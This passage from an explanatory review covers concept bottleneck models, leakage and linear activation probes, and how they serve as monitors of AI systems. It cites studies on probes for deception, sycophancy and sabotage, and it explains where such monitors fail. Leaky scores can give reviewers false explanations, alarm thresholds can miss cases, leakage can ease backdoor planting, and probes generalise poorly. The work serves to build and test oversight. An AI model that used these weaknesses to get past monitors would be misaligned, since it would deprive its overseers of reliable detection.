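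Kalampalikis and colleagues restrict which concepts can affect which answers. In the clothing model, the designer allows "T-shirt" to depend on "tops" but not on "shoes". These restrictions eliminated the surplus accuracy even with graded scores. When the researchers removed them and kept only the links between concepts, the surplus returned at 30 points, or 8 if the model also had to treat certain categories as mutually exclusive. Training took about 1.6 times as long as for the ordinary bottleneck. The larger drawback is that someone has to know which connections are legitimate. That is easy for clothes, but few people could draw a reliable diagram of how "deception", "persuasion" and "role play" bear on whether a reply is harmful.

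A more direct approach penalises the extra information. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, point out that ordinary training only requires each score to be good enough to predict its concept. A representation that encoded the entire input would also pass. They therefore train a second predictor in the opposite direction, from the true concept to the model's internal value for it, and penalise the model when the two disagree:

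$$\text{loss} = L_{\text{answer}} + \beta L_{\text{concepts}} + \gamma L_{\text{extra information}}$$

For a yes/no concept, the last term is a penalty that pulls the internal value towards +3 when the concept is present and −3 when it is absent, regardless of what else is in the input. In the coin example, it would push the scores of 0.9 and 0.7 closer together. It also lets a reviewer know to enter +3 for "yes", whereas the right number was unclear in some of the bottleneck models in the previous section. But the penalty can't add a concept that the list leaves out. As it works better, the model's accuracy gets closer to what the true concepts allow, which is 60% on the clothing task.

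A side channel preserves accuracy by giving the missing information its own path from the input to the answer. The model may then answer without using the concepts, as with the unnamed neurons in Sun and colleagues' text generator. To prevent this, Kalampalikis and colleagues switch off the whole channel at random during training, so the model has to learn what it can from the concepts. They then estimate the share of accuracy contributed by the concepts and require it to exceed one half. If the share is close to zero, correcting a concept has no effect on the answer.

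On the clothing task, the side channel varied a lot for classes the categories can't separate, such as shirts and T-shirts, and hardly at all for trousers and dresses, which the categories identify fully. A designer could use this pattern to find where the list needs another concept. But someone still has to work out what the channel carries, and Parisini and colleagues note that there is no general method for interpreting such unknown concepts and adding them safely, especially in high-risk settings.

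### The case for allowing some leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, argues that researchers are wrong to treat all leakage as a defect. Labels are expensive, and nobody can identify every important concept in advance, so real lists are usually incomplete. With an incomplete list, a model without leakage will be inaccurate, and people will not use it. He proposes that designers control leakage instead of trying to eliminate it.

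His main experiment uses the bird photographs with only 22 of the 112 attributes. An independently trained bottleneck, which leaks very little, identified 47.6% of the birds. A second model, with 500 unnamed neurons alongside the 22 named ones, identified 73.3%. It predicted the listed attributes about as well, with an average AUROC of 0.937 compared with 0.939 for the first model. Its accuracy was also higher on average as the number of listed attributes corrected went from none to all 22.

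The second model responded well to corrections because, at each training step, it also had to give the right answer with every listed concept set to its true value. Without this requirement, several leaky models gained nothing from corrections or became less accurate. Adding it made even an ordinary network correctable, though that network had never been trained to predict the concepts. After training, the 22 neurons that Espinosa Zarlenga had chosen for the corrections tracked their concepts with an average AUROC of 0.808.

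He calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions. The first concerns the residual $R$, the part of the representation outside the listed concepts. It must hold everything that the input $X$ reveals about the answer $Y$ beyond the true concepts $C$:

$$I(Y; R \mid C) \approx I(Y; X \mid C)$$

The other condition is that each concept's own contribution to the answer is in the part of the representation that a correction changes. A model for the two coins could meet both conditions by using one neuron for $c_1$ and an unnamed neuron for $c_2$. Correcting $c_1$ would then leave the information about $c_2$ intact. With the scores of 0.9 and 0.7, the correction would overwrite that information.

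Espinosa Zarlenga also checked whether the leaky bird model used the named concepts as the independent model does. For each species, he compared the five inputs with the largest weights in each model. On average, 4.31 of the five were the same. Two independent models trained from different random starting points shared 4.45, and the leaky model without the extra training shared only 2.01. This is good evidence that the two models use the named concepts similarly. The comparison doesn't measure what the 500 unnamed neurons contribute together, and the 26-point gap in accuracy suggests that they contribute a great deal.

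Parisini and colleagues, by contrast, advise designers to train several predictors on the true concepts before building anything else. If even the most flexible predictor is not accurate enough, and no more labelled concepts are available, they consider the task unsuitable for a concept-based approach with that data.

The researchers also give a reason to be cautious about good results from corrections. Some models keep two vectors for each concept, one for its presence and one for its absence, and a correction selects between them. If training includes corrections, the model can learn to put more information about the answer into whichever vector matches the truth. A correction then helps because it selects the more informative vector, and the concept's meaning may contribute little. The researchers found this effect in two of five data sets. It can't arise in the same form in the bird model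 with unnamed neurons, where a correction only sets a number to 0 or 1.

### Which view suits monitoring

How much a missing concept matters depends on what the monitor's users need from the concepts. Suppose a request filter has "asks for a working exploit" on its list but nothing about the owner's permission. Without leakage, it will turn away professional testers or let attackers through, and its developers will see the errors. With benign leakage, where information about permission reaches the decision through a side channel, the filter could get most of these cases right. But a reviewer comparing two requests that differ only in permission would see the same concept scores and different decisions. If the information leaked into the exploit score instead, the scores would differ too, giving the reviewer a plausible but false explanation for the decisions.

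Espinosa Zarlenga replies that an incomplete list prevents any model from fully explaining its predictions, whether it leaks or not. This is true if the explanation has to cover why an answer is right. But a reviewer of an AI system more often wants to know why the model gave the answer it did. In a model without leakage, the listed concepts explain that, though not how the model computed their scores. Leakage inside a named score is therefore hard to defend in monitoring. A separate channel is easier to accept if the monitor reports how much the channel contributed and sends a case to a person when the contribution is large.

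Even a separate channel carries risks that the defence of leakage does not resolve. Espinosa Zarlenga agrees that it is legitimate to worry that corrections may stop working when the data changes, and that a model may rely on accidental correlations. He sets these objections aside because such correlations affect neural networks in general. That is a fair reason to leave them out of a paper on concept models, but a monitor has to work on unfamiliar data and against people trying to defeat it. Parisini and colleagues cite work in which leakage made it easier to plant a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes the model's predictions.

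An ordinary model doesn't use a probe's score to compute its answer, but the score can still vary with an unlisted property, and the alarm threshold then matters. With the four scores from the coin example, an alarm at 0.5 would catch every case of $c_1$. If an operator raised the threshold to 0.8 to reduce false alarms, the monitor would miss every case in which $c_2$ was also true, even though the probe's AUROC is 1.

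Leakage in the full sense returns when a team trains a second classifier to combine the scores of several probes into one alarm. This is a sequentially trained bottleneck, and the second classifier can learn to use any information the scores contain beyond the concepts they are meant to measure. To test for this, the team can label a sample of past cases by hand, both for each concept and for whether the alarm should have sounded, then train another classifier to predict the alarm label from the concept labels alone. If the alarm that uses the probes' scores does better than this classifier on new cases, the scores are leaking. If both do much worse than a classifier with access to the full activations, the list probably lacks a concept that matters for those cases. The test can't reveal concepts that matter only for dangers nobody foresaw, because the sample contains no examples of those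 dangers.

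## Who writes the list of concepts, and how long it can be

Koh and colleagues chose the concepts for their bird model from 312 attributes that people had already labelled. They kept the 112 that are usually present in at least ten of the 200 species, as Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2023) describe in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*. This rule ensures plenty of examples for each concept, but it drops attributes that mark out a single species. A monitor may depend on concepts that rare, and its designers seldom have a labelled list to start from.

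### Where a list can come from

Experts can list the concepts they already use, as radiologists did for the knee X-rays, but labelling examples of each one is slow and expensive. A language model can write a list in minutes. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Concise and Descriptive Attributes for Visual Recognition*, asked GPT-3 which visual features would distinguish each class in a photo. When several classes belonged to one group, they named the whole group and asked how its members differed.

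The answers formed a large, noisy pool, so the researchers searched it for a small, useful set. Their method trains a set of vectors, for example 32, to tell the bird species apart, with a penalty that keeps them close to the vectors of real attribute descriptions. It then replaces each trained vector with the nearest unused attribute in the pool. The researchers scored photographs for each attribute with CLIP, which turns pictures and texts into comparable vectors.

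The 32 attributes identified 60.3% of the birds, and 400 attributes identified only 64.1%. Sixteen were enough to match the 47.4% that the researchers got from human labels for all 312 attributes. But some of that gain came from the scoring. When CLIP scored 312 human-designed attributes, they gave 52.6%, perhaps because of leakage.

The list can also come from a usage policy, the rules a company sets for what people may do with its model. Suppose a policy forbids helping anyone enter a computer system without its owner's permission. A designer could go through the rule clause by clause and list "gives working steps for getting in" and "the owner has not agreed", then add cases the rule allows, such as lecture notes on an old computer worm. Every alarm would then be tied to a rule that somebody has decided to enforce. But a rule written for people may depend on facts that the conversation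 doesn't contain, such as whether the owner agreed.

In *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026) extracted their list of concepts from a trained image classifier instead of writing it themselves. They used a sparse autoencoder to split the classifier's activations into features and discarded those that were hardly ever active. For each remaining feature, they showed GPT-4.1 ten images that activated it strongly and ten that did not, and asked for a short name. They then merged names with nearly the same meaning.

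A name is only a guess about what a feature responds to, so the researchers had GPT-4.1 label about 1,000 images for each name and trained a concept bottleneck model on those labels, rather than using the features themselves as concepts. Naming and labelling cost about $0.16 per concept, or roughly $44 for the 278 bird concepts.

With about five concepts behind each decision, the model with the extracted list identified 73.7% of the birds, compared with 69.1% for a model with a list written by a language model and 76.7% for the original network. On photographs of skin lesions, the three figures were 72.8%, 64.6% and 79.4%. Language models had proposed concepts for the lesions that no photograph can show, such as "warm to the touch". The extracted list also had odd entries. Some concepts for ordinary moles referred to skin tone, probably because GPT-4.1 read too much into how the researchers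 had highlighted the skin around the mole.

### One name, different examples

A network learns a concept from labelled examples, so two data sets can produce different results under the same name. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested this on a classifier that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of place. They fitted a weighted sum of labelled concepts to reproduce the classifier's answers, once using the labelled photographs in ADE20k and once using those in Pascal. For an ice-hockey arena, the concepts with the largest weights included "grandstand", "goal" and "ice rink" when they used ADE20k, but were "plaything" and "road" when they used Pascal.

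The researchers also trained two probes for each of 32 concepts, one on each collection. The probes worked well on their own data, with a mean AUROC above 0.85. But the two probes for a concept had an average cosine similarity below 0.1, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones. The researchers suspect this is because the collections contain different mixes of photographs. Dogs, for example, appear in 12% of the Pascal images and 0.5% of the ADE20k images.

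Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, offer a way to anticipate this problem without labelling any concepts in the new data. A designer trains a classifier to tell activations from the two data sets apart, then converts its error rate $\epsilon$ into a distance:

$$\hat{d} \approx 2(1 - 2\epsilon)$$

The distance is 0 if the classifier can only guess and 2 if it makes no mistakes. In tests with simple drawings of coloured shapes, the distance had a correlation above 0.9 with the probes' errors on the new data.

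Some concepts are also harder to learn than the classes they are supposed to explain. Ramaswamy and colleagues compared the two using average precision, which is high when a classifier ranks true examples at the top, adjusted for how common each label is. The median was 7.6% for the concepts and 37.5% for the kinds of place. It was 2.3% for bird attributes and 65.9% for bird species. "Bathroom" scored 43.3%, higher than all five concepts that explained it best, including "toilet" (39.9%) and "bathtub" (11.1%), so it is doubtful that the classifier recognised a bathroom by first recognising a bathtub.

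The comparison somewhat favours the classes, because their figures came from models trained to recognise them, while the concepts' figures came only from linear classifiers on the activations of a general image network. For the places, using activations from a network trained on places made no significant difference. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using only concepts that are easier to learn than the class. This isn't always possible in monitoring, which may require a concept like "the owner has not agreed" even if it is hard to learn.

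### When a model supplies the labels

Labelling is the expensive part of every approach, so researchers increasingly leave it to vision-language models, which relate pictures to text. In *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?*, Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025) compared labels from three such models with existing reference labels, keeping the original list of concepts so that only the labels differed. Precision is the share of a model's "yes" labels that were right, and recall is the share of true cases the model found.

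| Labelling model | Drawn shapes: precision, recall | Celebrity faces: precision, recall | Birds: precision, recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 32%, 30% | 58%, 65% | 53%, 58% |
| Grounding DINO | 18%, 64% | 56%, 54% | 97%, 90% |
| LLaVA | 13%, 13% | 69%, 67% | 92%, 66% |

The shapes look easy to label, but the researchers suspect that computer-drawn images differ too much from the models' training data. They also note that larger models might label better, and the ones they tested are small by current standards.

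Poor labels did not always lower accuracy on the task. In predicting gender from the faces, one bottleneck model trained on CLIP's labels scored 0.99 on F1, a combination of precision and recall, compared with 0.95 for the model trained on the reference labels. Yet its average AUROC for the concepts was 0.41, below the 0.5 expected from guessing, compared with 0.75 with the reference labels. Leakage on this task, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.41 with the reference labels and between 0.42 and 0.99 with machine labels, although on the birds the machine-labelled models leaked less.

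Schmalwasser and colleagues show how a trained predictor can hide bad concepts. Their task was to name a drawn object, such as a red striped square, from its colour, texture and shape. Guessing would be right 2.8% of the time. They compared a predictor trained on the model's concept scores with one that applied the correct rule to those scores.

| Source of the concept labels | Concepts correct | Answers correct, trained predictor | Answers correct, true rule |
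|---|---|---|---|
| True labels | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| True labels, 25% random errors | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| True labels, but on very different images | 77% | 100% | 21% |
| CLIP | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| DINOv3 | 58% | 100% | 78% |
| Grounding DINO | 85% | 100% | 4% |

Random errors did little harm because they tend to cancel out. If $\tilde{c}$ is the label from the model, $c^*$ the true label and $h$ the activation, training on the model's labels can still give the right probe when

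$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\tilde{c} - c^*)\,h\big] = 0$$

This means the labelling errors are unrelated to anything in the activations. If a model labels "boat" whenever it sees water, the errors all push the probe towards water, and more images won't help. Similarly, a language model that labels every text about secrets as "deception" would produce a probe for secrets. The researchers propose ranking labelling models by how strongly their errors correlate with the activations. Grounding DINO was the best of the three by that measure, but its concepts did worst under the true rule. A designer therefore also needs to check how large the errors are.

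### Why random words can work as well

Yan and colleagues replaced the GPT-3 attributes with phrases of one to five words drawn at random from the English vocabulary. With 512 concepts, the random words identified the birds as well as the attributes did. Accuracy was not much lower with 256 but dropped sharply with 64. The researchers also tried near-synonyms such as "red wings" and "yellow wings", which beat random words only on short lists.

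A predictor can reproduce a network's answers from concept scores even when the concepts have nothing to do with the input. Suppose a network represents a picture as an activation of two numbers, 0.6 and 0.2, and we invent scores for two arbitrary words, "teapot" and "invoice", though the picture shows neither. The "teapot" score is the sum of the two numbers, 0.8, and the "invoice" score is the first minus the second, 0.4. Half the sum of the scores is 0.6 and half their difference is 0.2, so a predictor can recover the entire activation from the scores and answer as the original network would.

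The list doesn't always have to be as long as the activation. Suppose all activations lie in a space of only $m$ dimensions, with the columns of $U$ as its axes. Let the rows of $P$ be $K$ random directions, which give the scores $c = Ph$. Schmalwasser and colleagues show that if $K$ is at least $m$, the scores determine the activation:

$$h = U(PU)^{+}c$$

The plus sign marks the pseudoinverse, a matrix that here reverses the effect of $PU$. A weighted sum of random scores can then reproduce the original network's outputs exactly. Real activations only roughly fit this assumption. Still, on CIFAR-100, a collection of photographs in 100 classes, models that used named concepts did only marginally better than models that used the same number of random directions.

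De Santis and colleagues reduce this effect by limiting how many concepts contribute to a decision. They count the smallest number of concepts needed to reach 95% of the total contribution, ignoring whether each contribution is positive or negative. For the sparrow in the worked example, the contributions of 1.2, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3 add up to 2.9. The three largest make up only 90%, so the count is four. On the bird photographs, their extracted concepts beat random words when this count averaged three to five. At ten or more, random words did about as well.

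The limit doesn't help if the labels already contain the answer. An earlier method assigned each concept to certain species and marked it as present only in photographs of those species. Even with random words as concepts, the method nearly matched the ordinary network while using only one or two concepts per decision, because learning to detect such a concept is almost the same as learning to recognise the species. The correction step that Sun and colleagues applied to their restaurant labels has a similar weakness.

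High accuracy is therefore poor evidence that probes measure the concepts they are named after. A team that combines hundreds of probes into one alarm can test this by replacing them with the same number of random directions and retraining the final classifier. If the alarm works just as well, its accuracy doesn't support the names. This is less of a problem for a probe with its own threshold, because a single number can't hold all the information in the activation.

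### Why concepts have to be chosen together

A concept's value depends on what else is on the list, so testing candidates one at a time and keeping the best does not solve the problem. In the two-coin example, neither coin predicts the answer alone, so this procedure would reject both. It could also fill a list with near-duplicates like "red wings" and "yellow wings". *Language in a Bottle* (2022) describes a method that scores a whole set of candidates by how well they separate the classes and represent the full pool. Either criterion alone worked better than choosing concepts at random or picking those most similar to the class.

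Relations also matter when someone corrects a score. A bird with grey wings usually has a grey tail, but many concept models predict the two separately. In *Understanding Inter-Concept Relationships in Concept-Based Models*, Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2024) checked whether the vectors models learn for concepts reflect such relations. In one test, each handwritten digit always had its own colour, so the vector for a digit should have been closest to the vector for its colour. In one popular type of model, this was not true for 13% of the concepts.

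The researchers then used related concepts to extend an expert's corrections. If the expert confirms that the wings and body are grey, their method fills in the tail's colour by averaging the expert's judgments of the most similar concepts. This improved accuracy on the birds when similarity was measured by how often concepts occur together in the labels and the expert had judged between 20% and 80% of the concepts. Accuracy fell by up to 10% when similarity was measured using the models' own vectors.

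Adding a concept to a monitor's list can change the meaning of the concepts already on it. If a designer adds "data theft" beside "cyber attack", someone has to decide again how to classify the "backup" script, and both probes may need new examples.

### What a person can read

In *Interpretability Is in the Mind of the Beholder*, Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2023) argue that whether a concept is interpretable depends on the person. The word "intraepithelial" may be essential to a doctor but useless to a patient. They therefore define the goal as a representation that lets a machine and a specific person communicate.

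In the simplest case, where the person's own concepts can vary independently, each score should depend on at most one underlying factor. To test this for a score $M_j$ and a factor $G_i$, one holds the factor at a value $g_i$, sets all the other factors to any values $g_{-i}$, and measures the change $d$ in the distribution of the score:

$$\max_{g_{-i}} d\Big(p\big(M_j \mid do(G_i = g_i)\big),\ p\big(M_j \mid do(G_i = g_i,\, G_{-i} = g_{-i})\big)\Big)$$

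Here $do$ means setting a factor by hand. For each score, there should be some factor for which this change is zero at every value. For example, a score for "working exploit" should not move when only the politeness of the request changes. A leaky score fails this test. The machine's concept also has to match what the person understands by its name, a match that Marconato and colleagues call alignment. A security engineer and a lawyer may mean different things by "cyber attack", and labels from a public data set may not fit either meaning.

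Even well-defined concepts become hard to use when there are too many. Ramaswamy and colleagues recruited 125 people online and divided them into groups that saw either 8, 16 or 32 concepts or ten example images per class. Each person viewed ten photographs. People in the concept groups marked which concepts were present in each photograph, while the screen showed a running score for each of four classes. Everyone then guessed which class the model had chosen.

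| Explanation | Median time per photograph | Present concepts that people recognised | Model's answer predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 17.4 s | 71.7% | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 27.5 s | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 46.2 s | 56.8% | 63.6% |
| Example images | 11.6 s | – | 60.0% |

The prediction figures for the concept groups assume that people chose the class with the highest score. When asked how many concepts they would prefer, 82% of participants chose 8, 16 or 32, and 6% chose 64. The researchers recommend using fewer than 32.

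That limit is less firm than it sounds. Participants in the study worked with at most 32 concepts, and their ability to predict the model's answer hardly changed between 8 and 32. Most of them knew little about machine learning, and the researchers expect that developers might accept longer explanations. The more recent study by Bogani and colleagues always used six concepts, so it can't show how the length of the list matters. The earlier study does show that checking every concept takes longer and becomes less reliable as the list grows.

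A person reviewing an alarm doesn't have to check every concept, so a monitor's full list can be longer than the part that person sees. De Santis and colleagues' bird model has 278 concepts but needs only about five for a typical decision. Allowing more concepts per decision, up to an average of 30, raised its accuracy only slightly, from 73.7% to an average of 74.2%. Another model, whose list was written by a language model, lost much more accuracy when its explanations were kept short, scoring 58.1% rather than 71.1%.

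Showing fewer concepts makes an alarm easier to read, but it doesn't reduce the work of defining, labelling and checking the full list. If a team can properly check only 30 concepts, a list of that length will leave gaps. A list of 300 will cover more, but the team will probably have to trust machine labels for most of them, and a classifier that combines the scores may work well even if many of the concepts' names are wrong.

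## Turning a definition into a probe

Before a probe can detect a concept, someone has to write labelled examples of the concept and train a classifier on them. Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues at the University of Toronto did this for ambition, investigation, democracy and envy in *What are They Thinking?* (2026). They say they chose these concepts "somewhat arbitrarily", so the study tests a method for building probes rather than which concepts are worth monitoring.

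### From a definition to pairs of sentences

The researchers started with a draft definition of each concept. They asked a language model for examples without showing it the draft, then each labelled the examples independently. If their labels relied on a feature missing from the draft, they added it. After two or three rounds, they had defined envy as resentment or discontent at another person's perceived advantage, which the envious person lacks and either wants or thinks necessary.

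Positive and negative examples should differ only in the concept, because a classifier will use any difference that predicts the label. If every envious example mentioned a celebrity, the probe could learn to detect celebrities. The researchers therefore collected 30,000 templates, each consisting of one to three sentences from an old book. For each template, GPT-4o wrote a contrast pair, which is one text with the concept and one without, both imitating the template's sentence structure. In one envy pair, the speaker in the positive example wants to wear another athlete's gold medal while the crowd cheers, and the speaker in the negative example hopes Jack does well in his running. The researchers also removed pairs containing words such as "envy" or "jealous".

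GPT-4o didn't always write what the prompt asked for, so the researchers had it label every text again using the definition, and kept only pairs whose texts got opposite labels. They checked this labelling against 360 to 600 hand-labelled texts per concept. For ambition and envy, they had first dropped texts on which the four human annotators disagreed too much or were unsure, so the accuracy figures for those concepts are for fairly clear cases.

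The medal example isn't entirely clear, because the speaker wants what someone else has but doesn't express the resentment that the definition requires. Near misses such as admiration appear among the negatives mostly by chance, because the prompt asked for texts irrelevant to the concept and ruled out even its opposite. This is a problem for monitoring, since a monitor would have to handle many of them.

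### Two ways to find a direction

Next, the researchers ran the texts through seven language models with between 0.5 and 9 billion parameters, saved the activations at every layer and trained linear classifiers on them. The usual method is logistic regression. It gives activation $h_i$ the score $s_i = \sigma(w \cdot h_i + b)$ and looks for the weights that minimise

$$-\sum_i \big[y_i \log s_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-s_i)\big] + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2$$

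Here $y_i$ is 1 if the concept is present and 0 if it is absent. The sum penalises confident mistakes, and the last term discourages large weights.

A simpler method subtracts the average activation of the negatives, $\mu^-$, from that of the positives, $\mu^+$:

$$\theta = \mu^+ - \mu^-, \qquad \text{score} = \theta \cdot h$$

The following example uses four invented activations of two numbers each. Both numbers are larger in formal writing.

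| Text | Activation | Score with $\theta = (2, 0)$ | Score with $w = (1, -1)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Envious, informal | (1, 0) | 2 | 1 |
| Not envious, informal | (0, 1) | 0 | −1 |
| Envious, very formal | (5, 4) | 10 | 1 |
| Not envious, fairly formal | (2, 3) | 4 | −1 |

The positives average (3, 2) and the negatives (1, 2), so the difference of means is (2, 0). Along this direction, the informal envious text scores below the fairly formal text without envy, and the AUROC is 0.75. Logistic regression with a very weak penalty moves towards the direction (1, −1), which ignores formality and ranks all four correctly.

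The difference of means fails here because the second pair is badly matched. If its negative had been equally formal, with an activation of (4, 5), the texts in each pair would have differed by (1, −1), and so would the means. With paired data, the difference of means is the average of the differences within pairs. Anything the two texts in a pair share cancels out, but an accidental difference that recurs across pairs becomes part of the direction.

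Logistic regression has no finite best answer when a direction separates the examples perfectly and there is no penalty on large weights, because scaling up the weights always reduces the loss. *Probing the Probes* (2025) reports that different training algorithms can then produce significantly different directions from the same data.

Neither method is always better. Bajwa and Poesio (2026) compared them in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, using a model with 8 billion parameters and test data that differed from the training data. The best logistic probe reached an AUROC of 0.722 for deception and 0.774 for high-stakes situations, while the best difference-of-means probe reached 0.696 and 0.737. For sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief), a difference-of-means probe did best, at 0.879.

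### How well the four probes worked

The table shows the Toronto results for Llama-3-8B, which has 32 layers and activations of 4,096 numbers. The probes read the activation of each text's last token. The "labelling" column gives GPT-4o's accuracy on the hand-labelled texts.

| Concept | Examples | Labelling | Layer 15: full probe | Layer 15: 80 weights | Layer 32: full probe | Layer 32: 80 weights |
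|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambition | 11,854 | 98% | 91% | 80% | 92% | 88% |
| Investigation | 8,296 | 92% | 90% | 79% | 92% | 87% |
| Democracy | 10,270 | 92% | 96% | 80% | 95% | 92% |
| Envy | 15,350 | 93% | 95% | 87% | 94% | 87% |

The researchers made the small probes by describing each activation by its position along the few directions in which activations of the original templates varied most. Probes with fewer than 80 weights still worked, and with 40 weights at the last layer, accuracy was between 81% and 89%, compared with 50% for guessing. A probe that small has little capacity to learn the concept by itself, which suggests that much of the information was already in the activations. Accuracy also dropped to about 50% when the researchers randomised the training labels.

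These figures come from texts that GPT-4o wrote in the same way as the training texts, so they are weak evidence of how well the probes work on other writing. Vocabulary also seems to explain much of the result. For ambition, a probe reached 87% using only the average of the words' starting vectors, before any layer had processed them in context.

A harder test used 50 stories per concept, each 32 sentences long. The concept appeared only in the two sentences that joined the paragraphs. When the ambition probe read each word's own activation, its average score across the stories rose above 0.5 in those two sentences and fell again afterwards. When it read the average of all activations so far, the pattern disappeared, because two relevant sentences had little effect on that average. The first result is encouraging, but we can't tell from an average over 50 stories how often the probe would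 raise a false alarm in a single story.

### Linking a concept to a prediction

A probe's score indicates whether a concept is present, not whether it affects the model's output. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) describes an earlier method for testing that effect. A user collects pictures of a concept, such as stripes, along with random pictures, and trains a linear classifier to separate the model's activations on the two sets. The concept activation vector $v$ is the classifier's direction, scaled to length 1.

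To find out whether stripes matter to the class "zebra", the method moves a photograph's activation slightly in that direction and measures the change in the zebra score. Let $g$ be the part of the network that turns activation $h$ into that score. The rate of change is a directional derivative:

$$S = \lim_{\epsilon \to 0} \frac{g(h + \epsilon v) - g(h)}{\epsilon} = \nabla g(h) \cdot v$$

The gradient $\nabla g(h)$ lists how quickly the zebra score rises with each number in the activation. Suppose it is (0.5, 0.1) and $v$ is (0.71, −0.71). Then $S$ is 0.28, so a small step towards "striped" raises the zebra score. If $S$ is positive for 80 of 100 zebra photographs, the concept's overall score for the class is 0.8.

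Any set of pictures, even a random one, produces a vector. The researchers therefore retrained each vector against different random pictures, typically 500 times, and kept a result only if the overall score differed significantly from 0.5. With 30 pictures per concept, they found that "arms" mattered more to the class "dumbbell" than the other concepts they tried. They also found that, in a model that graded diabetic eye disease, aneurysms typical of moderate disease raised the score for the mild grade. The model often confused the two grades.

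A monitoring team could use the same calculation to check whether the direction of a "cyber attack" probe affects a model's tendency to refuse. The result would hold only for small changes to the activation, and a probe can still be a useful detector even if its direction doesn't affect refusal.

### Choosing the layer

Early layers may not have combined the words enough to represent the concept. In the Toronto study, the starting vector of the last token gave accuracy close to 50%, because a single token out of context contains almost no information about envy or democracy.

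A layer can also contain the necessary information in a form that a linear probe can't read. Suppose one number in an activation records whether a reply agrees with the user, and another records whether the user is right. The reply is true if it agrees with a user who is right or disagrees with a user who is wrong. As with the two coins earlier, no weighted sum of the two numbers can separate true replies from false ones. If a later layer computes a single number for whether the reply is true, a linear probe can read it there. Layers after that may drop the number once the model no longer uses it.

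Simple concepts tend to be detectable in earlier layers. Kim and colleagues could detect colours throughout an image network, while accuracy for objects and people improved in higher layers. To choose a layer, Bajwa and Poesio repeatedly trained a probe on four fifths of the training pairs and tested it on the rest, then took the earliest layer with the highest AUROC. Of 32 layers, they chose layer 12 for deception, 19 for sycophancy and 20 for high-stakes situations. They suggest that more complex concepts need more layers. Three concepts in one model are weak evidence for this, and the choice of layer made little difference for deception, where every layer from 11 to 20 had an AUROC of at least 0.996.

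Abdelwahab and colleagues instead looked for the layer that best tracked each concept through the stories. In Llama-3-8B, this was layer 13 for ambition, 31 for investigation, 7 for democracy and 10 for envy. In the smallest model, which has 24 layers, it was layer 20 for ambition and 5 for democracy. A layer that suits one concept or model therefore may not suit another. In *Concept Probing*, Ribeiro, Leote and Leite (2025) propose choosing the layer automatically, based on how informative and regular each layer's activations are with respect to the concept.

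### Choosing the words

A reply of six tokens has six activations at each layer, and the designer has to combine them into one score, a step called pooling. Suppose a probe scores the first five tokens 0.1 each and the last one 0.9. Averaging the scores gives 0.23, while using only the last token gives 0.9. If the revealing word came earlier, the last token's activation might reflect it less clearly, although a language model can carry information forward from earlier tokens.

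The better choice depends on where the evidence is. In the sycophancy examples used by Bajwa and Poesio, the replies followed a fixed pattern and differed mainly in the final answer, such as the name of a country. Last-token probes did well, and probes that averaged over the reply did worst. Whether a conversation is high-stakes depends on the whole situation, and averaging probes were better at detecting this, with a best AUROC of 0.774 compared with 0.687 for last-token probes. A third kind of probe learns how much weight to give each token. In one sycophancy example, it put 38% of the weight on the answer.

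Activations from some words have to be left out of a probe's training data. In the deception examples, an opening instruction told the model that it was either an honest or a deceptive assistant. A probe trained on activations from this instruction could have learned to detect the word "deceptive", so the researchers used only activations from the reply, which was identical in both versions.

### Learning from a few positive examples

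A team looking for sabotage may have three confirmed cases and an enormous number of ordinary conversations. Tyagi and Heimersheim simulated this situation with spam emails and dishonest answers in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2025). They trained probes on one to ten positive examples, with either an equal number of negatives or many more (1,750 ordinary emails for spam and 340 honest answers for dishonesty).

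Using many negatives raised the average AUROC of the five best probes by 0.045 for spam and 0.055 for dishonesty. At a false positive rate of 1%, the probes caught 9.3 percentage points more of the spam and 3.4 points more of the dishonest answers. With 50 to 150 positives, the gain in AUROC almost vanished. It makes sense that many negatives help when positives are scarce, because a probe trained on one spam email and one ordinary email can use any difference between them, such as length or topic. A large set of ordinary emails includes examples of how much these features vary in emails that aren't spam.

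The researchers also had GPT-4o mini write more positive examples based on the real ones. Doubling the number this way helped about as much as doubling the number of real examples. Increasing it tenfold or twentyfold made the results worse, apparently because the probes began to learn the style of the generated texts.

A few positive examples may therefore be enough to start a probe, at least for a concept that the model already represents clearly. Spam is an easy concept, however, and the researchers used only examples where the model could tell whether the email was spam. A new form of sabotage could be much harder to learn from a few cases. When the researchers tested the probes on text messages instead of emails, training with many negatives raised the AUROC by 0.012 but lowered the share of spam caught at a 1% false positive rate by 3.1 percentage points.

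### How the examples define the concept

A probe learns whatever separates its positive examples from its negative ones, even if that differs from the written definition. Bajwa and Poesio trained deception probes on identical replies that followed different instructions. Their best AUROC was 0.992 on another test where only the instructions made a reply deceptive, but 0.706 on role-plays where the reply itself was either honest or a lie. Model size may explain part of this drop, since a similar probe by the safety organisation Apollo Research reached 0.964 on the same role-plays in a 70-billion-parameter model.

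Using a larger model doesn't remove the problem. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) took a model of that larger size and trained separate probes on five kinds of true and false statements, including facts, definitions and claims about fictional characters. The probes worked well on one another's data, but their AUROC was only about 0.55 on replies where the model had changed its answer to please the user.

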